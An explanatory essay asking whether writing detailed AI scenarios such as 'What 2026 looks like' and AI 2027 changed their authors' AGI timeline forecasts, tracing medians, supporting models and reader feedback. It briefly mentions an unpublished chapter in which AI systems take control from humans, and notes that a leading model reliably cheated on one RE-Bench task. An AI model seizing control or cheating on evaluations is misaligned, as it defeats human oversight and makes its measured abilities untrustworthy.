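# Whether writing detailed AI scenarios has changed their authors' forecasts

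## What it would take to show that a scenario changed its author's mind

An AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one way AI could develop. The author starts with the coming year, then writes each later year as if everything before it had happened, until the story ends. The best-known examples come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he directs. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, with the blogger Scott Alexander rewriting their drafts to make them more readable. In 2026 the organisation published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is built around the policies its authors recommend.

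People write scenarios partly to give readers who disagree with them something concrete to dispute. Authors also expect to learn something themselves, but it is hard to check whether the writing changed their forecasts, because they also build models, follow the news and talk to one another, and any of these can change a forecast.

### How the method works

Kokotajlo's method in 2021 was to write a history of 2022, then "condition on it, and write a future history of 2023", and so on. Conditioning on something means treating it as given, so when the author gets to 2025, he is guessing what that year would be like if the three previous years had gone as described. The *AI 2027* team also worked one period at a time. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again.

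In most forecasting, unlike in scenario writing, a forecaster gives a probability for one bounded question, such as whether an event will happen by a certain date, and waits for the outcome. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo recommended that kind of forecasting to everybody and called scenarios a complement to it. He also conceded that a full story is far less likely to come true than a single claim. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times).

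So an author can find every step reasonable and still not expect the whole story to happen. Some steps are unlikely even on their own. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs end up with in the story. The team had to pick something. Picking the most likely event every time wouldn't help either. If some wild event has a 3% chance each month, the most likely story never includes it, although the chance of at least one such event in three years is about two in three. A scenario is therefore poor evidence of what its author believes, and evidence of those beliefs has to come from somewhere else.

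Writing a scenario is said to help in two ways. Someone who has dismissed a possibility as crazy may force themselves to write it out and find that each step makes sense. Or someone who expects a certain outcome may try to write the path to it and find that, as Kokotajlo put it to Collier, "you can't fix the plot holes."

Both kinds of discovery can mislead. Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make it seem more probable, so a story may come to feel plausible because it is familiar, without any new evidence. That effect doesn't explain a plot hole as easily, but the author may simply have failed to imagine a way to fill it. Authors also don't always act on the holes they find. Kokotajlo admitted in 2021 that he found his own story implausible at numerous points, but could think of nothing better and moved on.

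### Medians, modes and changes that never happened

Most of the numbers are timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone. The central milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project calls this top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks. Lifland's working test for "much better" is whether the AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human.

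Two earlier milestones concern programming, because the authors expect that automating it will speed up AI research. The 2025 forecasts used the superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Later forecasts use the Automated Coder, which is somewhat less demanding. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The takeoff is the period from the automation of coding or AI research to superintelligence, and forecasters disagree about how long it will last.

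A forecaster's view about any of these dates is a spread of probabilities over many years. Here is an invented one for AGI:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| 2031–2040, spread evenly | 25% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

This forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, which makes it the mode, but gives only a 30% chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year. The cumulative probability passes 50% during 2029, which is the median. The median is later than the mode because AGI cannot arrive before today but could easily arrive decades after 2027.

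Suppose the forecaster writes a story set in the modal year, and a month later a journalist asks for a date and gets the median. The journalist compares the old "2027" with the new "2029" and reports a two-year delay, although no number in the table has changed. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticized several newspapers for roughly this mistake. At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal year and their medians were later. The launch post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, gave a clue in its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

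It is just as easy to miss a real change by following only the modal year. Moving five percentage points from 2028 and four from 2029 to the bottom row pushes the median into 2030 but leaves the mode at 2027. Lifland described a similar shift to Filan in 2026, saying that the team's medians had moved later since publication but the most likely year was "not that different".

Subtracting one median date from another is also misleading. Lifland's median was about 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AGI, which suggests a three-year wait, but Lifland's median for the wait itself was about 1.25 years. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and together these possible delays push the median date for AGI back by more than the typical wait.

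The output of a supporting model, a quantitative forecast built to accompany a scenario, is separate from its author's own forecast. In January 2026 Lifland expected the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model predicted, and AGI about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out some things that Lifland thought mattered. A correction can also shift the model's output by years while its author's own view changes much less.

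Forecasters can also change what they are forecasting. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates were for the world as they expected it to go or for a world in which nobody deliberately slows AI down. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) chose the world without a slowdown and acknowledged that some of them had already been assuming it. Comparing dates from before and after that decision therefore takes some care.

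### Five sources of an update

An update is a change in a stated belief, whether a date, a probability or a view about how something works. When a scenario's author reports an update, it could have come from any of five sources.

The most important source of a changed forecast here is the writing itself, when the author tries to get from one event to the next on paper and finds it easier or harder than expected. A clear sign of this is that the author's reason for the change refers to a particular step in the story. Noticing a new question also counts if the author goes on to form a view about it. Kokotajlo told Collier that he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about themselves once the 2021 story had reached that point.

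The effect of writing a scenario is easy to confuse with the effect of building its supporting model, since the same people do both in the same months. Lifland told Filan that the team finished much of its forecast of computing power early and used it in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when changing the story's dates would have been "a pretty large amount of work", so the dates mostly stayed the same. A model can thus change its authors' minds without changing the narrative. Perhaps nobody would have built the model without the scenario, but that would make the change an effect of the project as a whole. If the same forecasters could have built the same model without a story, the storytelling did not cause the change.

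Feedback from readers has been part of the practice from the start. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) planned for participants to write future histories and then criticise the implausible parts of each other's, such as by asking "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" A reader needs a specific story to raise that objection. Hundreds of people reviewed the text of *AI 2027* while its authors were writing it. Afterwards, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the authors offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on a forecast important enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. An update of this sort owes something to the scenario, but it came from showing the text to someone else.

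Colleagues influence forecasters even when no one is writing a scenario. In August 2025 Kokotajlo gave the end of 2029 as his median for AGI and mentioned a good conversation the day before with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster. If a colleague objects to a passage in the scenario, that is a reader's reply, but a general argument about AI progress is a colleague's influence, even if the colleague has read the scenario.

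The remaining source of changes in a forecast is outside events, such as a new AI system, a benchmark result or a company's revenue. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed this mainly to faster progress in AI coding than its authors had expected. Much of the evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes with a given success rate.

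### The record that would separate them

Telling these sources apart requires a dated record of what the author believed before writing the scenario, a dated record of what they believed afterward, and the author's own reason for the difference. Readers can't know whether anything changed without the earlier record, and they will mistake the date in the story for the author's opinion if the later one is missing. If only the reason is missing, the timing is weak evidence that the scenario caused the change, because something else happens in the field every month that could explain it.

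An update from November 2026 meets this standard well. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human team working without AI. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of its authors now expected the milestone in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The biggest single reason they gave was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Both forecasts and the reason for the change are on record, the forecasts are less than three months apart, and the reason is an outside event. The supporting model played a part, since they reran their forecast using only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, but the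 METR report gets the credit because it was the new information.

It also helps to compare the author with people who were not writing a scenario. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described many people reconsidering their timelines after the same report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When forecasters who are not writing a scenario move in the same direction in the same fortnight, the writing can explain little of the author's change.

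Equally clean evidence of the effect of writing would be a forecast made on the day drafting began and another made on the day it ended, before anyone else had read the text and before the next big model came out. *AI 2027* has no such pair of forecasts. It was first drafted in early 2024 and published in April 2025, so all five sources had more than a year to affect the forecasts.

One weakness of the existing records is that they rely partly on memory. Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 by mid-2024. He began the published explanation with "I forget why I updated", then suggested that spending time around people with shorter timelines may have been a reason. Some of the early numbers are also reconstructions. Kokotajlo's "2070" for 2018 is a guess at his median, based on a 30% chance by 2040 that he had entered on the forecasting site Metaculus.

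Even recent self-reports have problems. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one forecaster placed their own medians between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely and withdrew the statement. After thinking harder, they had moved towards slightly longer timelines and were close to Lifland. They added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". If a little more thought can change a forecast, a shift of some months after writing a scenario may mean very little. Scenario authors also have a reason to speak well of the method, because they have put years into it.

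The few authors are not independent of one another. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story and was *AI 2027*'s lead author. He and Lifland share a model and sometimes defer to each other. For example, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate for AI's usefulness in coding partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought it was slower. If his and Lifland's forecasts shift together, that is weaker evidence of a scenario's effect than the same shift in two unconnected forecasters.

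Finally, people announce changes of mind more readily than they announce the lack of one. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) put an expert's reversal in its headline, and a newspaper would be unlikely to do the same for an expert whose views had stayed the same. A forecaster who finishes a scenario without changing any beliefs will usually not publish anything about it. Regular updates partly correct for this, because they oblige forecasters to report even when little has changed. The August 2026 update is a rare example. Its authors had finished AI 2040 since their previous update, and they wrote that their timelines "haven't changed much". That is some evidence that writing AI 2040 did not move their dates, though two opposing influences could also have cancelled each other out.

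## "What 2026 Looks Like": a story that ran ahead of its author's forecast

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for the Vignettes Workshop, which took place online on 25 and 26 June 2021. He organised it with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, and they used "vignette" to mean a short scenario. He wrote the first half of the story at the workshop and the second half, which he found more difficult, in the weeks afterwards. He posted it on LessWrong on 6 August.

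Kokotajlo told participants that they didn't need realistic views about the future to take part, since the aim was to write down the views they had and improve them. They would revise their stories after each round of criticism and come away understanding their own views better. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) described the same process a few months later and added that authors should keep revising until complaints about realism subside. One purpose was to check that abstract views about AI, such as a theory of how it might cause extinction, have at least one plausible concrete version, so an author could learn something from a theory that failed the check.

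Kokotajlo's list of reasons began with much the same hope. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to describe the world economy in each year leading up to an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he couldn't write a consistent story like that himself, except for "a ridiculously fast takeoff".

Kokotajlo reported at the time that writing the story mostly taught him how ignorant he was. He had to make things up to get enough detail, and to keep the story realistic he had to keep asking what would really happen, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". He didn't say he widened any forecast as a result, but he expected the real world to depart from the story quickly. In 2026 he told Collier that reality had stayed closer to it than even he had expected.

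### His medians before and after

The AI Futures Project has pieced together Kokotajlo's median forecasts for AGI from his public statements:

| Date | What Kokotajlo stated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 | About 2070 (inferred) |
| Early 2020 | 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040 | About 2050 (inferred) |
| November 2020 | About 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 | 2030 |
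| August 2021 | "Something like 2029", as he recalled in December 2022 | 2029 |
| Early 2022 | 2029, as he recalled later | 2029 |
| December 2022 | Timelines "have shortened somewhat" since the story | 2027 |

By these figures, his median moved forty-three years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022. Forty years of that shift had happened by November 2020, seven months before the workshop, so the story came too late to cause most of it.

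The move from 2070 to 2050 exaggerates how much Kokotajlo's forecast changed. He raised one probability by ten percentage points, and the medians are guesses based on that probability. If a forecaster spreads the remaining probability thinly over many later decades, ten points can easily shift the median by twenty years.

The drop from 2050 to 2030 within a single year is harder to explain. The AI Futures Project gives no reason for it. One obvious possible cause is GPT-3, the language model that Kokotajlo's story takes as its starting point, which OpenAI introduced in mid-2020, but that is a guess. The November 2020 forecast was also for a slightly different event, the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. That point could come before AGI does. If Kokotajlo's median for AGI itself was 2032 that month, for example, he moved it by three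 years rather than one before August 2021, and the weeks he spent writing fall inside that interval. He left no separate forecasts for June, before the workshop, and August, after it.

The 2027 in the last row isn't in his December 2022 statement either, but it fits his 2025 remark that his median had been 2027 since 2022.

### The unpublished 2027 chapter

The published chapters cover 2022 to 2026. Chatbots become popular, and excitement about them peaks in 2023 and fades in 2024. In 2025, developers turn language models into agents by training them on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. The world economy is still growing at its usual rate, and there is no sign in the last chapter that anything drastic is near.

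In a December 2022 review in the comments under *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had started a chapter for 2027 in which AI systems took control from humans. He expected the story to reach runaway technological growth by about 2028 or 2029. He had found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, so he published the earlier years first and never returned to the chapter. He wanted this on the record because many readers who thought AGI was more than twenty years away had told him the story seemed about right, and he thought they hadn't noticed where it was heading.

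Kokotajlo gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2029, but he had written a story in which AIs took over in 2027. The difference between a median and a mode can explain part of this gap. He wrote what seemed most plausible at each step, and he could consistently have thought 2027 the most likely single year and 2029 the median. The story's original subtitle, "Daniel's median future", made the two easy to confuse. He later deleted it, but only because he preferred the main title.

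The format may also have set the story's pace. One reader wondered whether an author writing in two-year steps would tell much the same story as one writing in one-year steps, but spread over twice as many years. Nobody has tested this on Kokotajlo's story. If the effect is real, the takeover comes in the sixth chapter partly because of how much Kokotajlo tends to put in a chapter.

But if the gap between 2027 and 2029 was a real difference between what the story implied and what Kokotajlo believed, then he either discovered a consequence of his assumptions by writing the story, or already knew it and wrote the story around it.

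His account supports both. He said that the takeover looked imminent "based on how things shook out as the story developed", which sounds as if he discovered this by writing. But a few sentences later he said that the trends and models he used as a skeleton had predicted this outcome, and that the story was "flesh on those bones". Much of the skeleton came from Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster. Kokotajlo took her projections for the cost of computing and the efficiency of training methods, and made both improve about 50% faster in the near term. Anyone could extend those trends to 2027 without writing a story. By 2025 in his version, computing is ten times cheaper than in 2020 and training a giant model takes a tenth as much of it, so a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million.

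However, the cost curves don't show what an AI trained at that price can do, and takeover depends on abilities. Kokotajlo challenged doubtful readers to list the abilities an AI would need to speed up AI research or seize power, and then to look for one that the AIs in his story didn't already have in some weak form by 2026. That exercise needs a year-by-year account of abilities, which the story supplies. This is the best case for thinking that writing the story influenced his forecast. But Kokotajlo later recalled acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI telling him that the story seemed about right, and he has described good forecasting as paying attention to the right things early and then making fairly basic extrapolations. If well-informed people found the path unsurprising, he may have been able to foresee it without writing the story.

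His later medians are a better test. If drafting the 2027 chapter had persuaded him that takeover was closer than he thought, his median should have moved in the second half of 2021. He later recalled it as 2029 both when he was writing and in early 2022. These figures are rounded, so they would show a two-year shift but not one of a few months.

By December 2022 his median had reached 2027, the same year as in the abandoned draft. He attributed most of the change to public information but didn't say which information. He had joined OpenAI by then and was assuring readers that he wasn't relying on company secrets, so he was contrasting public information with private information, not with the effect of writing. Still, he named information as the main cause. In the same review he noted that an AI had learned Diplomacy sooner than he expected, though by a less general method, and that the reception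 of ChatGPT had relieved his doubts about putting chatbots at the centre of the story.

Kokotajlo admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were, after a reader suggested that he should lengthen his timelines slightly. So he can't have moved his forecast from 2029 to 2027 simply by checking whether the world was ahead of the story. New colleagues may also have influenced him, but it is unclear for how long, because the AI Futures Project dates his move to OpenAI to early 2022 in one entry and late 2022 in the next.

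The trends Kokotajlo started with and the news of 2022 therefore explain more about the dates than the writing does, but the evidence is thin. He never published the 2027 draft, and he described it sixteen months after posting the story, when 2027 was already his median and would have been an easy year to remember.

### How chatbots would describe themselves

Kokotajlo told Collier that writing "What 2026 Looks Like" led him to ask how chatbots would come to talk about themselves. This is the clearest effect he claims for the writing, though it does not concern dates.

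The published text partly supports this. By 2026 in the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, and they ask about the chatbots' feelings or desires millions of times a day. Kokotajlo had to decide how the chatbots would answer, and he reasoned from how companies train them. Training rewards answers that are well received. Users are disappointed when a chatbot knows nothing about itself, so chatbots learn a good deal about how they work. Contradictory answers embarrass the company, so each system settles on a consistent account. A flat statement that neural networks have no feelings bores people, and many don't believe it.

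He concluded that chatbots would end up talking about what pains and pleases them, and about the injustice of their position. He called this "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist term for workers' awareness of their shared interests. In the story, some companies try to forbid such talk, but users get around the ban, and the companies settle for making the chatbot give a disclaimer first.

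This is a new view about how something works, and Kokotajlo traces it to a particular point in the story. Someone else may have raised the subject, since he thanked everyone at the workshop and several people who had read drafts. But he credits the writing, and a forecaster who only estimates the date of AGI would have little reason to consider the question.

In October 2023 he went back to the comments and reversed this view. He still thought users disliked the restrictions, but he had overlooked that the best models would be the largest ones and that a handful of companies would control them. With so little competition, those companies could keep their chatbots from talking about sentience and ethics. He added that he could probably have worked this out in 2021 if he had thought longer and more carefully. Later, after Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models and xAI tried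 to give its chatbot a less guarded personality, he wondered whether his original prediction had been correct after all.

Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that he had been "partly right, partly wrong". Companies had begun with the flat denials he had predicted, but some had since moved away from them. Collier objected that Anthropic and xAI had acted out of conviction and not because customers demanded it. Kokotajlo replied that market forces would still determine whether others copied them, but conceded that he had probably put too much weight on those forces. He also said he hadn't foreseen that people would post their strange conversations with chatbots online, where they would become training data for later chatbots.

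### Corrections from readers

Readers prompted several changes to the story, most of them small. Kokotajlo had written that by 2024 most Americans would get their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. Katja Grace pointed out that this was probably an exaggeration, since many older Americans relied on television, radio and print, and many people who read news online went straight to news sites. Kokotajlo added a note accepting the point. He still expected social media to grow in importance by 2024 but no longer knew whether it would pass 50%.

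The day after posting, he learned that China already had a chatbot market worth $420 million a year, with ten million active users. According to an article he found, the world market was around $2 billion and growing by about 30% a year. He added these figures to the chapter for 2022, along with a prediction that growth would be faster. The figures were about 2021, so he could have found them by searching before he started writing.

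Another reader, summarising the story for a newsletter, described it as qualitative, without forecasts for figures such as world GDP or the size of the largest training run. Kokotajlo had meant it to be more quantitative, and he added material on both. The story's estimate for the largest training run of 2024, about 5 × 10^25 calculations, probably dates from this edit. The reader's comment got Kokotajlo to state a number, but there is no sign that it changed what he believed. In June 2024 a different reader noticed that the estimate exactly matched the central estimate of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures.

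He conceded more about the speed of cultural change. In the story, the internet of 2026 has split into political territories, and a "Christian Coalition" runs its own email, social network and payment system. A reader thought this would take longer, and Kokotajlo agreed that five years might not be enough and that predicting a complete set of right-wing services by 2024 was probably too bold. In early 2022 the fundraising site GoFundMe froze donations to a protest by Canadian truckers, and supporters switched to a Christian-run rival, GiveSendGo. Kokotajlo counted this as an example of the trend he had predicted.

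The longest argument was about dismantling the planet Mercury. Kokotajlo had written in his review that Dyson swarms, huge fleets of solar collectors around the Sun, might exist by 2028 or 2029. He defended the idea with a paper that proposed building one out of Mercury. A reader replied that no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the source of the light. Kokotajlo answered that the collectors could turn sunlight into electricity and beam it to Mercury by laser, losing perhaps 99% on the way. The reader then argued that so much power would melt the machinery on the surface. Kokotajlo accepted that getting rid of the heat was a serious problem, but he thought it might be solvable and announced no change to his dates.

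### Propaganda and other misses

AI propaganda fills much of the chapters for 2024 and 2026. Political campaigns and governments train models to shift opinion, websites use AI to censor and nudge their users, and the resulting polarisation leaves Western governments almost unable to act. In the December 2022 review, Kokotajlo said he had become a bit less concerned about this, "not sure why", and suggested he might just be in a more optimistic mood. He linked to a critique but didn't say it had persuaded him, and he thought it too early to tell whether events were departing from the story.

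He found reasons later. He learned that Russian disinformation had mattered somewhat less in 2016 than he had thought. After reading a long article on online censorship in 2023, he concluded that companies and governments were adopting the new AI tools for it more slowly than he had forecast. In 2026 he told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He said this might be because many technology companies in 2021 were openly on the left and moderated their sites accordingly, and he had assumed the trend would continue. He was still very uncertain, and thought the effect might have been as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing.

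Writing about propaganda in such detail evidently didn't fix the idea in his mind or expose the weak assumption. The same happened with video games. In the story's 2026, a popular kind of assistant plays games with users and chats about them. Kokotajlo told Collier that he hadn't considered how expensive it would be for a model to process a game's moving images, or how little extra revenue the feature would earn, and that he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side. He had asked himself throughout what would really happen, but he still included the gaming companion. A few minutes with a calculator might have caught that mistake, and longer thought might have caught the lack of competition among chatbot companies.

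### The other participants

If writing scenarios changes minds, the workshop should have produced more than one example. Kokotajlo had listed better understanding one's own views as a step in the programme. But in October 2021 AI Impacts reported only that it had held two small workshops where participants wrote vignettes. It published a selection of the stories but did not say what their authors had believed before or after. Kokotajlo appears to be the only participant to have recorded a change of mind.

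A comment under Kokotajlo's announcement is typical of what survives. The commenter sketched a future in which AI makes convincing ideologies so easy to produce that partisans take over the universities, research decays, and society forgets how to build such AI. People gradually become immune to the ideologies, but technology stagnates for many years before the culture is ready to return to scientific thinking. The commenter didn't say how likely they thought any of this was, either before or after writing it.

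## AI 2027: how the authors' dates moved while they wrote

Two *AI 2027* authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, left a series of forecasts, unlike the 2021 workshop participants, who left almost none. When drafting began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, and Lifland had just given 2038 in a workshop survey. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo had moved to 2028 and Lifland to 2031. Both have explained their changes, at least where they remember the reasons.

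### Fifteen months of drafts

Lifland, as he told Filan in episode 50 of AXRP, Filan's podcast, wrote most of the first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later, and the team worked on the scenario for another nine months. Kokotajlo had the overall vision and supplied much of the high-level narrative. Dean worked part-time, forecasting computing power and security, and helped with those parts of the story. Larsen did much of the drafting near the end, while Lifland worked on the timelines and takeoff forecasts. Alexander joined as a volunteer in October 2024.

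The story's date came from Kokotajlo's median, so Lifland spent early 2024 drafting a future that arrived eleven years before he expected it.

The draft that the team scrapped served as practice, and they had a full draft of the eventual scenario by December 2024. They then spent months editing it in response to comments. They developed the supporting forecasts alongside the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland later tried to reconstruct which had influenced which, and could do so only in part:

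| Supporting forecast | When they worked on it | What it did to the story |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | First version in early 2024 | They copied its numbers into the story |
| The AIs' goals | Early versions during drafting | It largely decided what the AIs in the story want |
| Takeoff | A borrowed model for the practice story, their own until the last minute | It helped them choose and space the milestones, and may have changed the story's speed |
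| Timelines | A very crude version at the start, the published one late | They used it mostly to check that 2027 was still plausible |

Even the practice story took its pace from someone else's calculation. The borrowed takeoff model was a simplified version of one by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development.

The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies involved. *AI 2027* credits these exercises and the research with giving the authors a much better sense of the strategic landscape. But the authors can't have learned much from the exercises about when advanced AI would arrive. According to the AI Futures Project, the exercise opens in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder. Players can discover that a government reacts sooner than they expected,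 but the date of the main timelines milestone is already fixed before play begins.

### Kokotajlo's extra year

Kokotajlo's case for 2027 began with his impression in early 2024 that AIs were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency. This is the ability to keep making progress on a task with many steps, noticing and correcting mistakes along the way. Developers had done little training aimed at this, so he thought increasing that training by a few orders of magnitude might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark whose trend suggested that AIs would still fall short of top scores after 2027, or perhaps even after 2026.

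He gave the same median year in February 2024 and again in January 2025, a month after the team finished its full draft. His median could have moved by some months during that year of writing without showing, because he gave only whole years.

In February 2025, Kokotajlo announced that his median had moved to 2028. He said there were many reasons, but the main one, in a statement that the AI Futures Project has republished, was that he was "convinced by the benchmarks+gaps argument" that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines forecast but not the story.

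### The benchmarks-and-gaps argument

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the argument in full two months later, in *Timelines Forecast*. They asked when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. A company meets their definition if it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

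Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a benchmark of difficult AI research engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. They used five of its seven tasks, leaving out one that was too easy to do well on by luck and one on which a leading model reliably cheated. They estimated that the best human could average about 1.5 with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. When they fitted such a curve to the record scores, it reached 1.5 sometime in 2026.

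An AI with that score still couldn't do an engineer's job, because the tasks it was tested on are short, require little background, and provide an automatic score to check its work against. The next step is therefore to list the milestones between such an AI and a superhuman coder, each strictly harder than the last. The AI must first handle software projects that take people about a month, then do so in codebases of more than half a million lines, then without ready-made tests and with only a vague description of what to build, and so on.

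For each gap, the forecasters estimated how many months AI developers would need to cross it if progress continued at its 2024 speed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates. These are the medians, in months:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
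| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The top row is based on the most calculation. At the midpoints of Lifland's ranges, an AI that had just mastered RE-Bench could reliably do tasks that take a little under three hours, and it would need to reach tasks that take about 89 hours, or a little over two working weeks. That is five doublings, which would take fifteen months at three months per doubling, close to the eighteen months that his simulation produced.

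The other rows rest more on judgment. Lifland suspected that an AI able to do long projects with good feedback would soon learn to work without that feedback. But AIs had repeatedly surprised him by improving quickly on tasks that are easy to check while affecting real work less than he expected. He settled on a median of six months, with a range from less than one month to forty-five. FutureSearch's forecasters tripled his median. They took seriously the possibility that AIs would not soon plan as well as people when feedback is hard to get, and they pointed out that an AI in a real company has to cope with the unclear and changing wishes of dozens of people.

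The simple totals are only a guide, since the model draws a value for each gap from a wide range and adds up those values. It then converts months of 2024-speed progress into calendar time. Later gaps take less time because better AIs help with the research. Lifland estimated that by the time a superhuman coder arrived, algorithms would be improving about 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI. The model also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, when AI companies may struggle to keep increasing their investment, which makes the date later. It then moves the date slightly earlier because companies have better systems internally than they have released.

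With these inputs, the median for a superhuman coder was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

The argument could plausibly lengthen Kokotajlo's timeline. In early 2024 he had been impressed that every benchmark seemed likely to be beaten by 2027. *Benchmarks and gaps* accepts that RE-Bench will be beaten soon, then adds time for the work that remains. But he had relied on a crude version of this reasoning from the beginning, so the idea of gaps can't have been new to him in February 2025. Presumably he changed his estimate of how large they were.

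In brackets after the announcement, Kokotajlo wrote that he was probably convinced because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, and by late 2024 many people in the field thought that scaling it up was yielding smaller improvements than before. If Kokotajlo was right about himself, he already had doubts from the news when the argument convinced him. The same argument might have left him at 2027 a year earlier, when he would have guessed at smaller gaps.

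Kokotajlo's explanation doesn't mention any step in the story. Jurkovic's forecasts make it still less likely that the drafting was responsible. In December 2024, Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* put the median for AGI in 2027. The following April, a comment under the essay *Thoughts on AI 2027* that is almost certainly Jurkovic's gave the second half of 2028. (Jurkovic later moved to the end of 2029, and then, in a November 2026 edit to the 2024 post, back to about the end of 2027.) So Jurkovic, who had worked on the model but not the narrative, moved in the same direction as Kokotajlo, by about the same amount, in the same few months.

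### Lifland's seven years

Lifland's median moved much further, and in the other direction:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Distance between them | Lifland's reason for his change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years | |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | 8 years | Forgotten, but partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years | Early versions of the timelines model, and higher RE-Bench scores than he would have guessed |
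| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years | The finished timelines model, which he only partly trusted |

Kokotajlo has no statement from mid-2024 or December 2024 on the list, but he gave 2027 both before and after.

Lifland's forecast moved by seven years, and at most four of those have anything to do with the supporting model. These are the three years it moved between mid-2024 and December and the one year it moved afterwards. Those four years also have other causes. The RE-Bench scores, an outside event, explain part of the three-year change, but Lifland didn't say how much.

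The last year is also hard to attribute to the model alone, because by then Lifland and Jurkovic had built a second version around new evidence. In March 2025, METR's report on time horizons found that the best model it had measured could complete coding tasks that take a person fifteen minutes 80% of the time. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks that take ten working years on the same scale, which would require task length to double about sixteen times. If each doubling takes four and a half months, the superhuman coder arrives after six years, in 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives after about three years, in 2028.

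Lifland gave each of these patterns a 45% chance and the remaining 10% to a slowdown. After he allowed for AI speeding up the research, among other adjustments, the model's median for the superhuman coder was August 2027. His own median was 2030, because the model might be flawed or incomplete and because other ways of forecasting pointed to later dates. He then added a year for the step from superhuman coder to AGI.

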